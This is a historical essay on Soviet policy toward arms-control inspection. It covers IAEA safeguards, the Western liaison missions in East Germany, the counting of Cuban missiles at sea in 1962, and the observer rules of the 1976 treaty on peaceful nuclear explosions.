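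India was more difficult. In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to sell it about 200 tons of heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Potter reports that India received about 55 tons before it completed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in November 1977. The safeguards would begin only when India put Soviet heavy water into the Rajasthan power station. India hoped to make enough heavy water itself, so it may have bought the Soviet supply as insurance, hoping never to use it and trigger the inspections.

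An American who discussed the sale with Soviet officials told Potter that the officials had not initially noticed several ways India could avoid the controls. This suggests carelessness more than a plan to help India escape inspection. But the Soviet Union was unwilling to be much stricter than its competitors. In talks among nuclear suppliers in the 1970s, it supported the principle that customers should accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, but would not impose this condition unless other suppliers did too.

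### The American and British offers

Article III did not require inspections in the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). India, Brazil, Sweden and several others wanted the same safeguards to apply to every state. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium argued that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage if their competitors were exempt.

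Timerbaev considered the commercial argument mostly an excuse. He thought some governments faced opposition at home to giving up nuclear weapons and found it more respectable to complain about business secrets. But the concern was older than the NPT, since fear of commercial spying was one reason Euratom had wanted its own inspectors.

Foster suggested that the United States open its civilian plants to IAEA safeguards, provided the offer clearly helped win agreement on Article III. The offer would take effect only after safeguards became compulsory in other countries. Johnson approved the plan in April 1967 and announced it on 2 December, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the first nuclear reactor. The IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those directly connected to national security. The activities open to inspection included privately owned power stations and plants that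 made or reprocessed their fuel. Britain made a similar offer three days later.

The Soviet Union made no such offer. Rusk had raised the idea with Gromyko in June, saying it would be politically realistic, given the resistance elsewhere, for both countries to put their civilian reactors under safeguards. Gromyko answered that this had nothing to do with the subject of the treaty.

The Soviet Union also had practical reasons for refusing. According to Timerbaev, it had never fully separated its civilian and military nuclear work, and it used some civilian research reactors for secret military research as well. The Americans could exclude their military plants from their offer, but Soviet officials would have found it harder to decide which buildings an inspector could enter without seeing military work.

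The American and British offers were slow to produce inspections. Britain's agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980, while the Soviet Union waited until 1985 to open a few of its civilian plants to inspectors. The agency had little money for inspections in nuclear-weapon states, so it visited only a few of the plants they made available.

### The charge of double standards

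Quester agrees with the Soviet view that inspecting American or British power stations would do little to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Both countries were allowed to make bombs in military factories, so they had no need to divert plutonium secretly from civilian power stations. But he thinks a Soviet offer would still have helped persuade other governments to join the treaty, and he attributes the refusal to an old dislike of inspection.

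The Soviet defence relied on a principle Moscow had supported for years, that the amount of inspection should match the amount of disarmament. On this view, West Germany should accept full inspection because it was giving up the right to any nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union need not accept any because the treaty did not require it to scrap its own. This was at least consistent with Zorin's 1961 distinction between control over disarmament and control over armaments.

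The principle is less convincing when applied to the countries that had to admit inspectors. They had no nuclear weapons to destroy. The IAEA was inspecting the civilian plants and material they were entitled to keep, to make sure these were not used to make weapons. Moscow had always refused to allow inspection of what the Soviet Union itself kept.

The nuclear powers also promised in the treaty not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else, but Article III provided no way to check this. The IAEA had no right to visit Soviet or American bases to see whether the two countries were keeping their promise. The United States benefited from this gap as much as the Soviet Union did, and its offer of December 1967 did not close the gap, because the offer covered only civilian plants.

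The Soviet position on espionage was harder to defend. For two decades Soviet officials had said that foreign inspectors would be spies. Yet when West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors might learn their industrial secrets, Soviet spokesmen dismissed complaints that the safeguards would be too troublesome or discriminatory. Revealing missile locations was more dangerous than losing trade secrets, but that did not explain why the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors visit an ordinary civilian power station.

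## Observation on military ground: missions in Germany and missiles leaving Cuba

For more than forty years, the Soviet government let British, American and French officers drive around East Germany observing the Soviet army, though it would not let inspectors into an ordinary civilian power station. In November 1962, Soviet crews uncovered nuclear missiles leaving Cuba so that American sailors could count them. Both cases count against the idea that Moscow opened only places of no military value, although neither was an inspection under an arms treaty.

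### The right to tour East Germany

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a zone of Germany, and their commanders needed a way to deal with one another. The Soviet command agreed to exchange liaison missions with the British in September 1946 and with the Americans and the French in April 1947, as Stewart recounts in *Huebner-Malinin Agreement creates Military Liaison Missions* (2022). Under each agreement, the two sides sent small teams of equal size to each other's zones.

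The U.S. Military Liaison Mission reprinted the American agreement in its official history for 1982. The agreement let each side send 14 people, including clerks and radio operators, while the British agreement allowed 31. Members of the American and Soviet missions had "complete freedom of travel wherever and whenever it will be desired", without an escort, except where military units were stationed. They had to ask to enter a headquarters, a barracks or a factory, and the host had to deal with the request within three days.

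The host also had to supply food and fuel. In 1982 the Soviet army was still giving the Americans seven tons of coal a month in winter for their house in Potsdam, and coupons for 2,500 litres of petrol a month. The Americans used some of this petrol on drives to spy on the Soviet army.

The agreement made the missions responsible for liaison between the two commanders. The American history calls liaison their primary mission and intelligence a secondary, confidential one, but many more of its pages cover intelligence.

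### What the teams saw

American teams made 586 tours in 1982, drove about 641,000 kilometres and shot more than 3,000 rolls of black-and-white film. On average, nearly three teams were out each day. They wore uniforms and drove marked cars. About 50 other staff, including analysts and equipment specialists, supported the 14 pass-holders, according to the U.S. Army's *US Military Liaison Mission Ends October 3 1990*.

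The teams worked out the Soviet army's yearly routine by watching roads, railways and training grounds. Field training ran from mid-January to mid-April and from mid-June to mid-October. At the end of each period, aircraft brought in conscripts and took home soldiers who had finished their service. Thousands of troops on the move could have looked like preparations for war, but the teams confirmed that soldiers were leaving as others arrived and that the training areas were empty. In July they followed Soviet, East German and Polish units to and from a large Warsaw Pact exercise. They also photographed roads, terrain and obstacles for American units that might have to fight there.

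The teams' most useful finding was often that nothing unusual was happening. If Soviet forces had been preparing to attack, the teams would probably have seen signs of it or been shut out. According to the mission's history, just getting into East Germany was informative, but the reassurance did not last long. The mission therefore tried to keep teams there at all times.

The Soviet command limited what the teams could see by closing parts of the country. According to von Kostka's *Licence to spy*, permanently closed areas covered about a quarter of East Germany, and temporary closures usually brought the total to between 25 and 33 per cent. The American history suggests that some divisions may have trained without ever leaving the closed areas, so the teams would have missed them. But many units had to use public roads or railways to reach their training grounds, and the teams could watch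 them on the way.

### Detentions and the killing of Major Nicholson

Touring was dangerous. East German security police followed the cars, and Soviet troops sometimes tried to trap them. Soviet or East German forces detained American teams eight times in 1982. Once they got into the car, mistreated the crew and took their equipment. A Soviet officer was seriously injured in a separate attempt to trap a team. The Soviets declared three Americans unwelcome because of the two incidents.

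The East German government gained nothing from the agreements and resented them. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, a mob badly damaged the American house in Potsdam in 1965 and threw rocks at an officer's car. Relations with the Soviet liaison officers could be much friendlier. On December 28, 1982, seven of them came to the same house with their wives to collect presents, and two days later they gave a party in return.

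On 24 March 1985, less than two weeks after Gorbachev came to power, a Soviet sentry shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson near a tank shed at Ludwigslust. *Major Arthur D. Nicholson, Jr. Becomes Last Cold War Casualty* (Quinn, 2013) says that Nicholson was unarmed and in uniform, and that his car carried the mission's plates. He and his driver, Staff Sergeant Jessie Schatz, knew that guards there had sometimes reacted violently. The mission's history for that year, quoted in National Review (2005), says they stopped in the forest to watch and listen as they approached.

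American officials admitted that Nicholson had been photographing equipment inside the building. They also said the area had been closed to western personnel as recently as 20 February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concedes Officer Took Military Photos* (1985). They still called the use of deadly force "totally unjustified". The arrangement continued after the killing, and the American mission operated until October 1990.

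Nicholson was not an arms inspector, because the Soviet Union had not agreed to any limit on its tanks at Ludwigslust. The teams reported to their own commanders, and the liaison agreement gave them no procedure for challenging the Soviet side about what they found. They had access because the four armies had occupied a defeated Germany and divided it between them, and nobody had asked the Germans for permission.

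The tours also took place outside Soviet territory, but they let Moscow's rivals observe the Soviet forces in East Germany, which would have been central to any war in Europe. Moscow presumably accepted this because Soviet teams were doing the same in West Germany and would have lost their access if the western teams had lost theirs.

### Khrushchev accepts inspectors and Castro refuses

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles if Moscow did not.

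In a letter of 27 October, President Kennedy demanded that the weapons be put out of action "under effective United Nations arrangements" (Kennedy 1962, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*). In return he offered to lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev replied the next day that he had ordered the missiles home and was "prepared to reach agreement" on letting United Nations representatives verify the dismantling. The State Department later copied his words on verification into a record of the two leaders' understandings.

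He had not consulted Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader. U Thant, the UN's acting secretary-general, flew to Havana on 30 October and found Castro furious about the promise. The State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN, November 1*, sent by the American mission to the UN, summarises Thant's account. Castro would not allow any outside inspection on Cuban soil, even of abandoned sites, though he said the UN could inspect on the high seas. Castro's own officials had not seen the sites either, because Soviet troops had kept Cubans away from the missiles.

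Two weeks later, Thant said that Castro was insisting on reciprocity for any inspection, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1781 from USUN, November 14*. That would presumably have meant inspections in the United States too.

Castro's anger suggests that Khrushchev had made the offer in good faith, without arranging for Cuba to block it. But Soviet negotiators would accept visits to the sites only after the missiles had gone, according to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, a day-by-day account by the US Navy. The inspectors would have seen bulldozed launch pads rather than working weapons.

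Vasily Kuznetsov, Khrushchev's envoy in New York, then suggested an arrangement that did not need Castro's consent. Moscow would hand over photographs of the dismantled sites and a list of the ships taking the missiles home. American ships could come alongside these vessels to count the missiles. He said there were 42 missiles. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated that Cuba held 48 medium-range missiles and at least 24 with a longer range.

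Washington wanted to put inspectors on board the ships. The State Department's *Telegram 1200 to USUN, November 5* warned negotiators that inspection from alongside could not rule out every deception, and that the Soviets could falsify the time or place of a photograph. But it allowed them to accept inspection from alongside if all the equipment was on or above the main deck. It also told them to keep asking for UN inspection in Cuba to guard against hidden missiles. Castro never allowed it.

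Moscow also proposed that the Red Cross inspect ships bound for Cuba. Washington agreed, but the two governments could not settle who would pay for the inspectors' ships or how long the inspections should last. The Soviet side saw no need for inspections after about 12 November, and the Red Cross needed at least a week to start.

### Counting missiles at sea

The United States accepted the plan for outbound ships on 7 November, and the Soviet Union named nine vessels. The Navy put cameras and Russian interpreters on its own ships. The agreed rules barred the Americans from stopping a Soviet ship or having its hatches opened, according to Stevenson's *Telegram 1710 from USUN, November 9*.

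On the first day, several Soviet ships were not on the agreed route, which seemed to surprise the Soviet diplomats in New York. The head of the US Navy told his commanders to find them. The destroyer *Perry* caught up with the *Volgoles* and signalled, "Show me your missiles, please. I must see them." The Soviet crew refused.

The Soviet captains had the canvas over their missiles rolled back the next morning, after Washington had told its ships to remind them of the agreement. The captain of the *Leninsky Komsomol* at first uncovered only the nose and tail of one of his eight missiles. He kept the Americans waiting for several hours while he asked Moscow for instructions, then took off the rest of the canvas.

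The missiles had a second, watertight cover under the canvas. Washington told its crews not to ask the Soviets to remove this inner cover, so the crews never saw the bare missiles. They counted long cylinders of about the right size and shape, some on wheeled transporters.

| Soviet ship | Main inspection, November 1962 | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| *Alapayevsk* | 8 | 0 |
| *Bratsk* | 9 | 2 |
| *Dvinogorsk* | 9 | 4 |
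| *Labinsk* | 9 | 2 |
| *Leninsky Komsomol* | 9 | 8 |
| *Volgoles* | 9 | 7 |
| *Anosov* | 10 | 8 |
| *Polzunov* | 10 | 5 |
| *Kurchatov* | 11 | 6 |
| Total | | 42 |

The total matched Kuznetsov's figure, but the loads on some ships did not match the Soviet lists. The American reports were sometimes inconsistent too. On the evening of 9 November, the American negotiator John McCloy told Kuznetsov that the *Labinsk* had neither of the two missiles it was supposed to carry, although the Navy had recorded two on its deck that morning.

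The quarantine ended on 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to remove his bombers from Cuba as well. Three ships took 42 of them home in early December. Bakaev's *Memorandum from the Head of the USSR Merchant Fleet* (1962) says that two of the captains had the packing opened when the Americans asked to photograph the aircraft.

Unlike treaty inspection, these checks were a single concession in a crisis. The Soviet Union agreed to them while the American navy surrounded Cuba, and the two governments worked out the rules in a few days. The United States gained no right to look at Soviet ships or missiles again. The missiles were on their way back to the Soviet Union, so a photograph could not help an enemy aim at them.

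### What nobody checked

Counting 42 missiles showed that the missiles on the Soviet list had probably left, but not that Cuba had no others. Zorin had favoured this limited kind of control in 1961. American aircraft partly checked for other missiles by continuing to photograph the island, despite Soviet and Cuban objections, but rumours of missiles in Cuban caves lasted into 1963.

Soviet military records later supported the lower count. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, reports that 36 warheads for the medium-range missiles reached Cuba. The quarantine had interrupted the delivery of other missiles.

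The warheads were harder to check than the missiles. Kuznetsov said that any nuclear weapons in Cuba would leave with the missiles, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, but the Americans had no good way to confirm this. A Navy helicopter flew over the *Bratsk* with a neutron detector, which can pick up radiation from nuclear material, and got an unclear result. Further flights over the *Bratsk* and the *Polzunov* found nothing, and the Navy cancelled the rest.

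The United States may have been searching the wrong ships. In early 1963, CIA analysts spent three months investigating the *Aleksandrovsk*, a cargo ship that was not on the Soviet list. An American aircraft had photographed it on 10 November with six vans for missile nose cones on board. Anderson, in *On the Trail of the Alexandrovsk*, could conclude only that the ship might have carried warheads. The Soviet records suggest that it did, and that all the warheads for the medium-range missiles probably left Cuba on it.

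Another 98 nuclear warheads for shorter-range weapons stayed behind: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for small rockets and 6 bombs for the aircraft. American intelligence did not know they were in Cuba, so Kennedy had not specifically asked for their removal, and in early November Moscow was planning to leave them there. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, told Castro on 13 November that "even with ground inspections, it is practically impossible to find the warheads". If he was right, the UN inspectors Castro had kept out might have missed them too.

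Mikoyan later decided that Castro was too unpredictable to have nuclear weapons, and Moscow agreed to take them back. The *Arkhangelsk* left Cuba with all 98 on 1 December. The United States did not know what the ship was carrying. Former American officials did not learn that the weapons had been in Cuba until 1992, when Soviet veterans told them at a conference in Havana.

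## Why Moscow agreed to observers at peaceful nuclear explosions

On 28 May 1976, Leonid Brezhnev and President Ford signed a treaty setting rules for peaceful nuclear explosions. It was the first treaty Moscow signed that would let American inspectors into the Soviet Union itself, to measure certain large explosions. Moscow wanted to keep using nuclear explosives for engineering, and Washington would accept the biggest projects only if it could check them.

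### Oil, gas and a canal

Soviet engineers used nuclear explosions to extract more oil and gas, put out burning gas wells, create underground storage space and send shock waves through the earth's crust for geologists to study. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, counts 124 of these explosions between 1965 and 1988. Most were small, but some released between 80 and 140 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

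The American programme, Plowshare, carried out 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973. Its director, Gerald Johnson, told Timerbaev, who took part in the treaty talks, that the Americans soon lost faith in it because the profits were small and the environmental risks considerable. By the mid-1970s the United States had no plans for more explosions. Timerbaev admits that the talks were really only about limits on Soviet explosions.

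The most ambitious Soviet plan was for a canal meant to refill the shrinking Caspian Sea. It would divert water from the Pechora, which flows north to the Arctic, into the Kama, which feeds the Volga and so the Caspian. The canal would be 70 miles long, and nuclear explosives would blast out more than half of it, according to Time's *Saving the Caspian*.

To dig a canal this way, engineers bury a row of charges and fire them together so the craters join into a trench. Soviet engineers tried this in the Perm region in 1971 with three charges of 15 kilotons each. For the whole canal, Sonicbomb, a website about nuclear testing, mentions a proposal for several hundred charges, with up to 20 fired at a time. In September 1974, Henry Kissinger's advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the most efficient size was up to 400–600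 kilotons per charge. Smaller charges would also work, but the engineers would need more of them, which would cost more and produce more radioactivity.

### The gap in the 1974 treaty

Charges of that size became a diplomatic problem in July 1974, when Brezhnev and President Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited each underground weapon test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries would monitor each other by national technical means, mainly distant seismic stations, and exchange data about their test sites.

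Soviet weapons officials had first wanted a quota that allowed one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The Americans would not discuss numbers at that stage. Timerbaev adds that such a complicated scheme would have needed strict monitoring, which the Soviet side was not prepared to accept. So fear of inspection was one reason Moscow settled for a simpler and tighter limit on weapon tests.

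The treaty did not cover peaceful explosions, because Moscow insisted on dealing with them separately. A nuclear device for digging a canal works the same way as a bomb, so Soviet designers could have tested a 500-kilotonne warhead away from the test site and claimed the explosion was for excavation.

Kissinger, then secretary of state, argued about peaceful nuclear explosions with Andrei Gromyko at the Moscow summit, shortly before the signing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that it was Gromyko who offered an exchange of observers. Kissinger asked how close the observers could go and what they could inspect. Gromyko joked that his side would give them soap to wash their hands. Kissinger later said that the Soviets might put the American inspector "in a dacha in the Crimea". Gromyko also said that if the two governments failed to agree on the observers' duties,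 the Soviet Union would be free to go ahead with its explosions.

Moscow gave up very little by making such an offer. Kissinger replied that the United States would not ratify the weapons treaty until a second agreement covered peaceful explosions. But he treated the offer as a commitment. That September, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, he told officials that the Soviets had agreed to on-site inspection above 150 kilotons, although nobody had defined what that inspection would involve.

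The United States had good reason to want measurements on the spot. Kissinger warned Gromyko that away from the test sites, where the Americans knew less about the rock, estimates of yield could vary by a factor of two or three. He believed at least four Soviet peaceful explosions had exceeded 150 kilotons in the previous three years, though Timerbaev's figures suggest that none had.

### What each side wanted

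Talks on the second treaty opened in Moscow on 7 October 1974 and took six rounds. Walter Stoessel, the American ambassador, led the US delegation, and Igor Morokhov led the Soviet one. Morokhov ran the Soviet explosion programme and had defended safeguards for other countries at the IAEA. An American briefing paper in the Ford Library suggests that much of the Soviet position may have been his own.

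Morokhov began by asking for no limits on the size or number of explosions. He said the Americans could rely on national technical means and on extra information selected by the host country. He also wanted an agreement to co-operate on peaceful explosions, including exchanges of scientists. The Soviet delegation would discuss observers only as part of that agreement, according to the State Department's *Telegram 16952 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

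American officials were divided over peaceful nuclear explosions. The Defense Department worried that Soviet designers would learn about weapons from them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, under Fred Iklé, disliked them altogether, while the Atomic Energy Commission hoped that a treaty might revive its own programme. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought that a complete ban would suit the United States, which had little to lose, but that Moscow would never accept it. They also expected trouble in the Senate unless the treaty had tight verification and either banned or severely limited explosions above 150 kilotons.

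At a meeting in February 1975, Iklé wanted to start by proposing a 150-kiloton limit on all explosions. Kissinger objected that Nixon had promised to consider larger ones if there was a way to monitor them, and that the Soviets would think the Americans were lying. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* shows that Kissinger preferred to be "tough" about observers and let Moscow decide whether the larger explosions were worth the trouble.

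A few days later, the American delegation described what observers might do at explosions that stayed entirely underground. Morokhov said the subject did not interest him, but he and his colleagues then asked several questions. He complained that the observers would go beyond verification and collect technical and commercial information, according to the State Department's *Telegram 2091 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. This was milder than the old Soviet complaint about spies, since knowledge of canal digging would not help another country target its missiles.

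Co-operation made observers easier for Moscow to accept. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, sent to Ford in June 1975, said that the Soviets would find it easier to admit observers, whom they preferred to call "representatives", under a co-operation agreement. The final treaty included a general promise to co-operate.

### Why the big single explosions had to go

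The Americans looked for a way to allow single explosions above 150 kilotons. The best idea depended on "clean" devices, which get little of their energy from splitting atoms and so produce less fallout. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought these devices differed enough from practical weapons in size and weight to reduce the risk of a disguised weapon test. But observers would have to collect rock melted by the explosion and take it home for analysis, at a cost of perhaps $5–10 million for the canal alone. Even then, data from clean, powerful explosions might eventually help Soviet weapon designers.

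In mid-1975 Washington privately offered to let Moscow fire groups of charges with a combined yield of up to a megaton, twice what the Americans had been proposing, if Moscow accepted a limit of 150 kilotons on each charge. The Soviet government accepted the basic idea in July but asked for a "limited number" of larger excavation charges. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported in a second *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that Moscow also wanted groups of up to two megatons.

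The negotiators set a limit of one and a half megatons for groups of charges and allowed no exceptions to the limit on single charges. *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explained that the negotiators had found no way to allow larger single charges without also allowing the weapon research that the 1974 treaty was meant to prevent. Moscow had wanted larger charges from the beginning but got only a promise in the State Department's *PNE Treaty* to consider them "at an appropriate time to be agreed".

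Under the treaty, a group explosion was several charges fired so close together in place and time that distant seismic stations could not measure them separately. Suppose the Soviet Union announced four charges of 150 kilotons each, or 600 in all. One charge of 450 kilotons and three of 50 would give the same total. A station thousands of miles away might measure that total fairly well and still miss the illegal 450-kiloton charge, so someone had to measure each charge at the site.

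This was why the treaty gave the other side a right to send observers whenever a group's planned total exceeded 150 kilotons. Below that total, a charge in the group could break the limit only if the announced total was false, and distant stations had a better chance of detecting a false total. For explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons, observers could come only if both governments agreed they were needed.

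Moscow could have avoided mandatory observers by giving up large group explosions. But if it also gave up large single charges, it would have had to dig the canal with small explosions, set off one after another or in small groups. The Ministry of Medium Machine-Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex, supplied the head of the delegation and hosted the talks in its building. So some of the officials with the most reason to keep Americans away from nuclear explosives were also among those who most wanted the canal.

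### A landmark or a bad precedent

The Ford administration presented the observers as the treaty's great achievement. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a public summary from the White House, called access to the sites a "landmark" and said the Soviet Union had never before permitted observers on its soil under an arms control agreement. The State Department's briefing for American allies called it a "singular breakthrough". But the public summary noted that Moscow still saw no need for on-site inspection under a complete test ban.

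Some Americans thought the treaty had the wrong goal. On 13 May 1976, two weeks before the signing, the presidential candidate Jimmy Carter called for a five-year halt to all nuclear explosions, including "so-called 'peaceful'" ones (Leonard 2017). After Carter won the election, his officials still asked the Senate to approve both the 1974 and 1976 treaties while they negotiated a complete ban.

At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in July 1977, Senator Frank Church asked whether the treaty would make peaceful nuclear explosions respectable (*Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, 1977). India had called its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, peaceful, and Church worried that other countries wanting a bomb could now say they were only following American and Soviet practice.

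Paul Warnke, who had replaced Iklé as head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that a complete ban would be far better but that this treaty was better than no limits. He pointed out that India had carried out its explosion when there were no restraints on peaceful explosions. That was a weak reply, because the treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union and would not have stopped India. Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, argued more convincingly that by setting the same limit for peaceful explosions as for weapon tests, the treaty openly recognised that peaceful explosions could have military benefits.

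American specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons had already raised Church's worry in 1974. They feared that helping other countries with peaceful explosions would legitimise the Soviet programme and encourage imitators. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought this fear overstated because a government deciding whether to build a bomb would care much more about its security than about a Soviet canal. They were probably right about motives, but a country that had already decided to build one could still find the Soviet example a useful excuse.

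Church also asked whether separate rules for peaceful explosions would make it harder to ban them later. Warnke said the difficulty already existed because the Soviet Union had an active programme. He thought the treaty was valuable mainly as a precedent for inspection, because Moscow had now accepted that national technical means were sometimes not enough, even with information supplied by the host. He hoped to build on this in the talks on a complete ban.

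### How much Moscow conceded

Warnke had a point. Moscow had now promised to admit some inspectors as a matter of right, so it could not decide at the last moment that a large group explosion needed no observers. It had also dropped its demand for unlimited explosions, which Habib considered a major change.

The Soviet Union would have to admit observers only if it chose to fire a group of explosions with a combined yield above 150 kilotons. It would also choose the place and date, and the observers would have no right to examine the explosive device. They would probably see a remote stretch of canal rather than a weapons laboratory or a missile base.

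Most of the programme could continue without observers. Morokhov's delegation had said explosions below 100 kilotons could meet most needs for work that stayed underground. Warnke told the Senate that about half the Soviet explosions seemed to be for the oil and gas industry and about a third for studying the earth's crust. Only five had been cratering explosions for water projects, and the CIA believed these experiments had ended by mid-1972.

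The 1963 test-ban treaty was another obstacle to the canal. It prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, and blasting open a long trench would throw a lot of debris into the air. Soviet officials counted only solid particles as debris, while the Americans also counted gas. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought the canal would break the rule even under the Soviet definition. Edward Giller, a general working for the American energy research agency, expected the Soviets to have trouble at 150 kilotons, "let alone a ceiling of 500kt". Washington had won the right to observe large excavations that its experts doubted Moscow could legally carry out.

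## How the observers at a peaceful nuclear explosion would have worked

Ford and Brezhnev signed the rules for these observers on the same day as the treaty. The *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) is far more detailed than the inspection articles for Antarctica, the Moon or the seabed. It specifies how many people could come, how long they could stay, what they could photograph and how densely the host had to pack the hole above the charge. The rules bound both countries equally, but in practice the observers would have been Americans in the Soviet Union.

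### What each size of explosion required

The host's duties grew with the planned total yield. For a group of explosions, this was the combined yield of all the charges. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) counted explosions as a group if each followed the previous one within five seconds and their positions could be linked in a chain by lines of up to 40 kilometres each. Five charges in a row, 30 kilometres apart, would have counted as one group, although the first and last were 120 kilometres apart.

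| Planned total yield | What the host had to report beforehand | Observers | What they could check on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 kilotons | Purpose, date, place, total yield and type of rock | None | Nothing |
| 50–75 | Also the yield, position, depth and timing of each charge | None | Nothing |
| 75–100 | Also a detailed description of the rock | None | Nothing |
| 100–150 | Also the buildings on the site and a large-scale map | Only if both governments agreed | Purpose, rock and depth of the charge |
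| 150–500 | The same | By right | Also the yield of each charge |
| 500–1,500 | The same | By right | Also tremors near the site, to detect an undeclared charge |

The protocol would have made even the smallest explosions less secret. In 1977 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet Union rarely announced its nuclear tests. Moscow would have had to announce every peaceful explosion at least 90 days before putting the charge in the ground, and report the actual time and yield within 90 days after the explosion. The Americans could have asked questions about this information for a year. In an emergency, presumably including a burning gas well, the host could have given as little as 30 days' notice if the explosion did not exceed 100 kilotons.

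The State Department told American allies that the observers' rights increased with the opportunity for cheating. It thought distant seismic stations and Soviet data would be enough to show that no charge had exceeded 150 kilotons if the explosion was below 100 kilotons. Between 100 and 150 kilotons, observers could confirm the type of rock, which affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground far away, but they would have no right to measure the yield themselves.

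### A group of five charges

Suppose Soviet engineers wanted to dig a stretch of canal with five charges of 120 kilotons each, in separate holes 150 metres apart. Each charge is below the 150-kiloton limit, and the total of 600 kilotons is below the 1,500-kiloton limit for a group. Because the total is above 500 kilotons, the observers would have all the rights in the table.

Article I of the protocol adds two conditions. One is a minimum depth:

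minimum depth in metres = 30 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4)

The 3.4th root of 120 is about 4.09, so each charge must lie at least 123 metres below the surface. A charge of that size would still throw out a crater at that depth, so it could be used to dig a canal.

The other condition makes sense only as a limit on small charges, meaning that a group above 500 kilotons may include no more than five charges of 50 kilotons or less. The text says that such a group may "not include more than five individual explosions", each with a planned yield of no more than 50 kilotons. Taken literally, this is impossible, since five 50-kiloton charges total only 250 kilotons. The example has no small charges, so it passes. A group of four 120-kiloton charges and six 30-kiloton ones would total 660 kilotons and fail, because it has more than five small charges.

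The two governments would then have followed a timetable, counting back from the day when the engineers began putting the charges in the holes:

1. At least 180 days before, Moscow announces the purpose, place, date and total yield.
2. At least 150 days before, Washington says whether its observers will use American or Soviet instruments. If it chooses American ones, it also lends Moscow a complete set to study.
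3. At least 60 days before, Moscow gives the yield of each charge, its position to within 100 metres, its depth to within a metre and its timing to within a tenth of a second. It also describes the rock around each charge.
4. At least 35 days before, two more sets of American instruments arrive at a Soviet port in sealed containers.
5. At least 20 days before, one of these sets reaches the site. The observers can be there from the twentieth day.

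Moscow also had to give the planned firing time of each charge, to the nearest second, at least two days before the explosion. If it changed its plans in a way that required more checking, it had to wait at least 90 days after announcing the change, unless Washington agreed to an earlier date. It could not, for example, announce a total yield of 90 kilotons and raise it to 160 the week before the explosion.

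The observers could watch the engineers place each charge and fill the hole above it, then watch the entrance to the hole until everyone left the site before the explosion. Afterwards, they could return at the same time as the Soviet staff. For a group of explosions totaling more than 500 kilotons, they could stay for eight days after the host declared the area safe.

### Measuring the yield from inside the hole

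The observers would have measured an explosion's yield from a few metres away, whereas distant seismic stations estimate it from a tremor that has crossed thousands of kilometres of rock. A White House summary in the Ford Library names one instrument for the close-range measurement, the SLIFER (Shorted Location Indication by Frequency of Electrical Resonance).

Before the explosion, Soviet workers would lower an electrical cable into the same hole as the charge while the observers watched. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable as it advances, short-circuiting it at the point the wave has reached. The cable is part of a circuit whose frequency depends on how much of the cable is still intact. An instrument records this frequency, which shows how far the shock wave has travelled at each moment and therefore how fast it is moving.

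A more powerful explosion produces a faster shock at the same distance. In the same rock, the distance at which the shock has slowed to a given speed is proportional to the cube root of the yield. Soviet engineers used 15-kiloton charges in their 1971 canal experiment. A 120-kiloton charge is eight times as powerful, and the cube root of eight is two, so its shock would be as fast at 30 metres as the smaller charge's at 15 metres. Observers who knew the shock speeds for explosions of known yield could therefore work out the yield of a new one.

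Many of the distances in the protocol are multiples of this cube root, which is about 4.93 for 120 kilotons. For a charge of that size, the far end of the cable had to be three times the cube root, or about 15 metres, from the bottom of the canister holding the explosive.

The calculation also depends on the rock, because a shock moves differently through dry, porous rock than through dense, wet rock. The observers could examine the rock that came out of each hole. The host also had to choose one of four further procedures, such as letting the observers watch the drilling of the part of each hole closest to the charge, or cutting samples from the wall of the hole at places they picked. For a 120-kiloton charge, the first procedure covered everything within 148 metres of the charge, so at the minimum depth of 123 metres the observers would have watched the drilling of the entire hole.

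An empty pipe or loose filling could let the shock run ahead along the hole and distort the instrument's reading. So for about 30 metres from each charge, the filling had to be at least 70 percent as dense as the surrounding rock. The observers could ask for a sample of every batch of filling.

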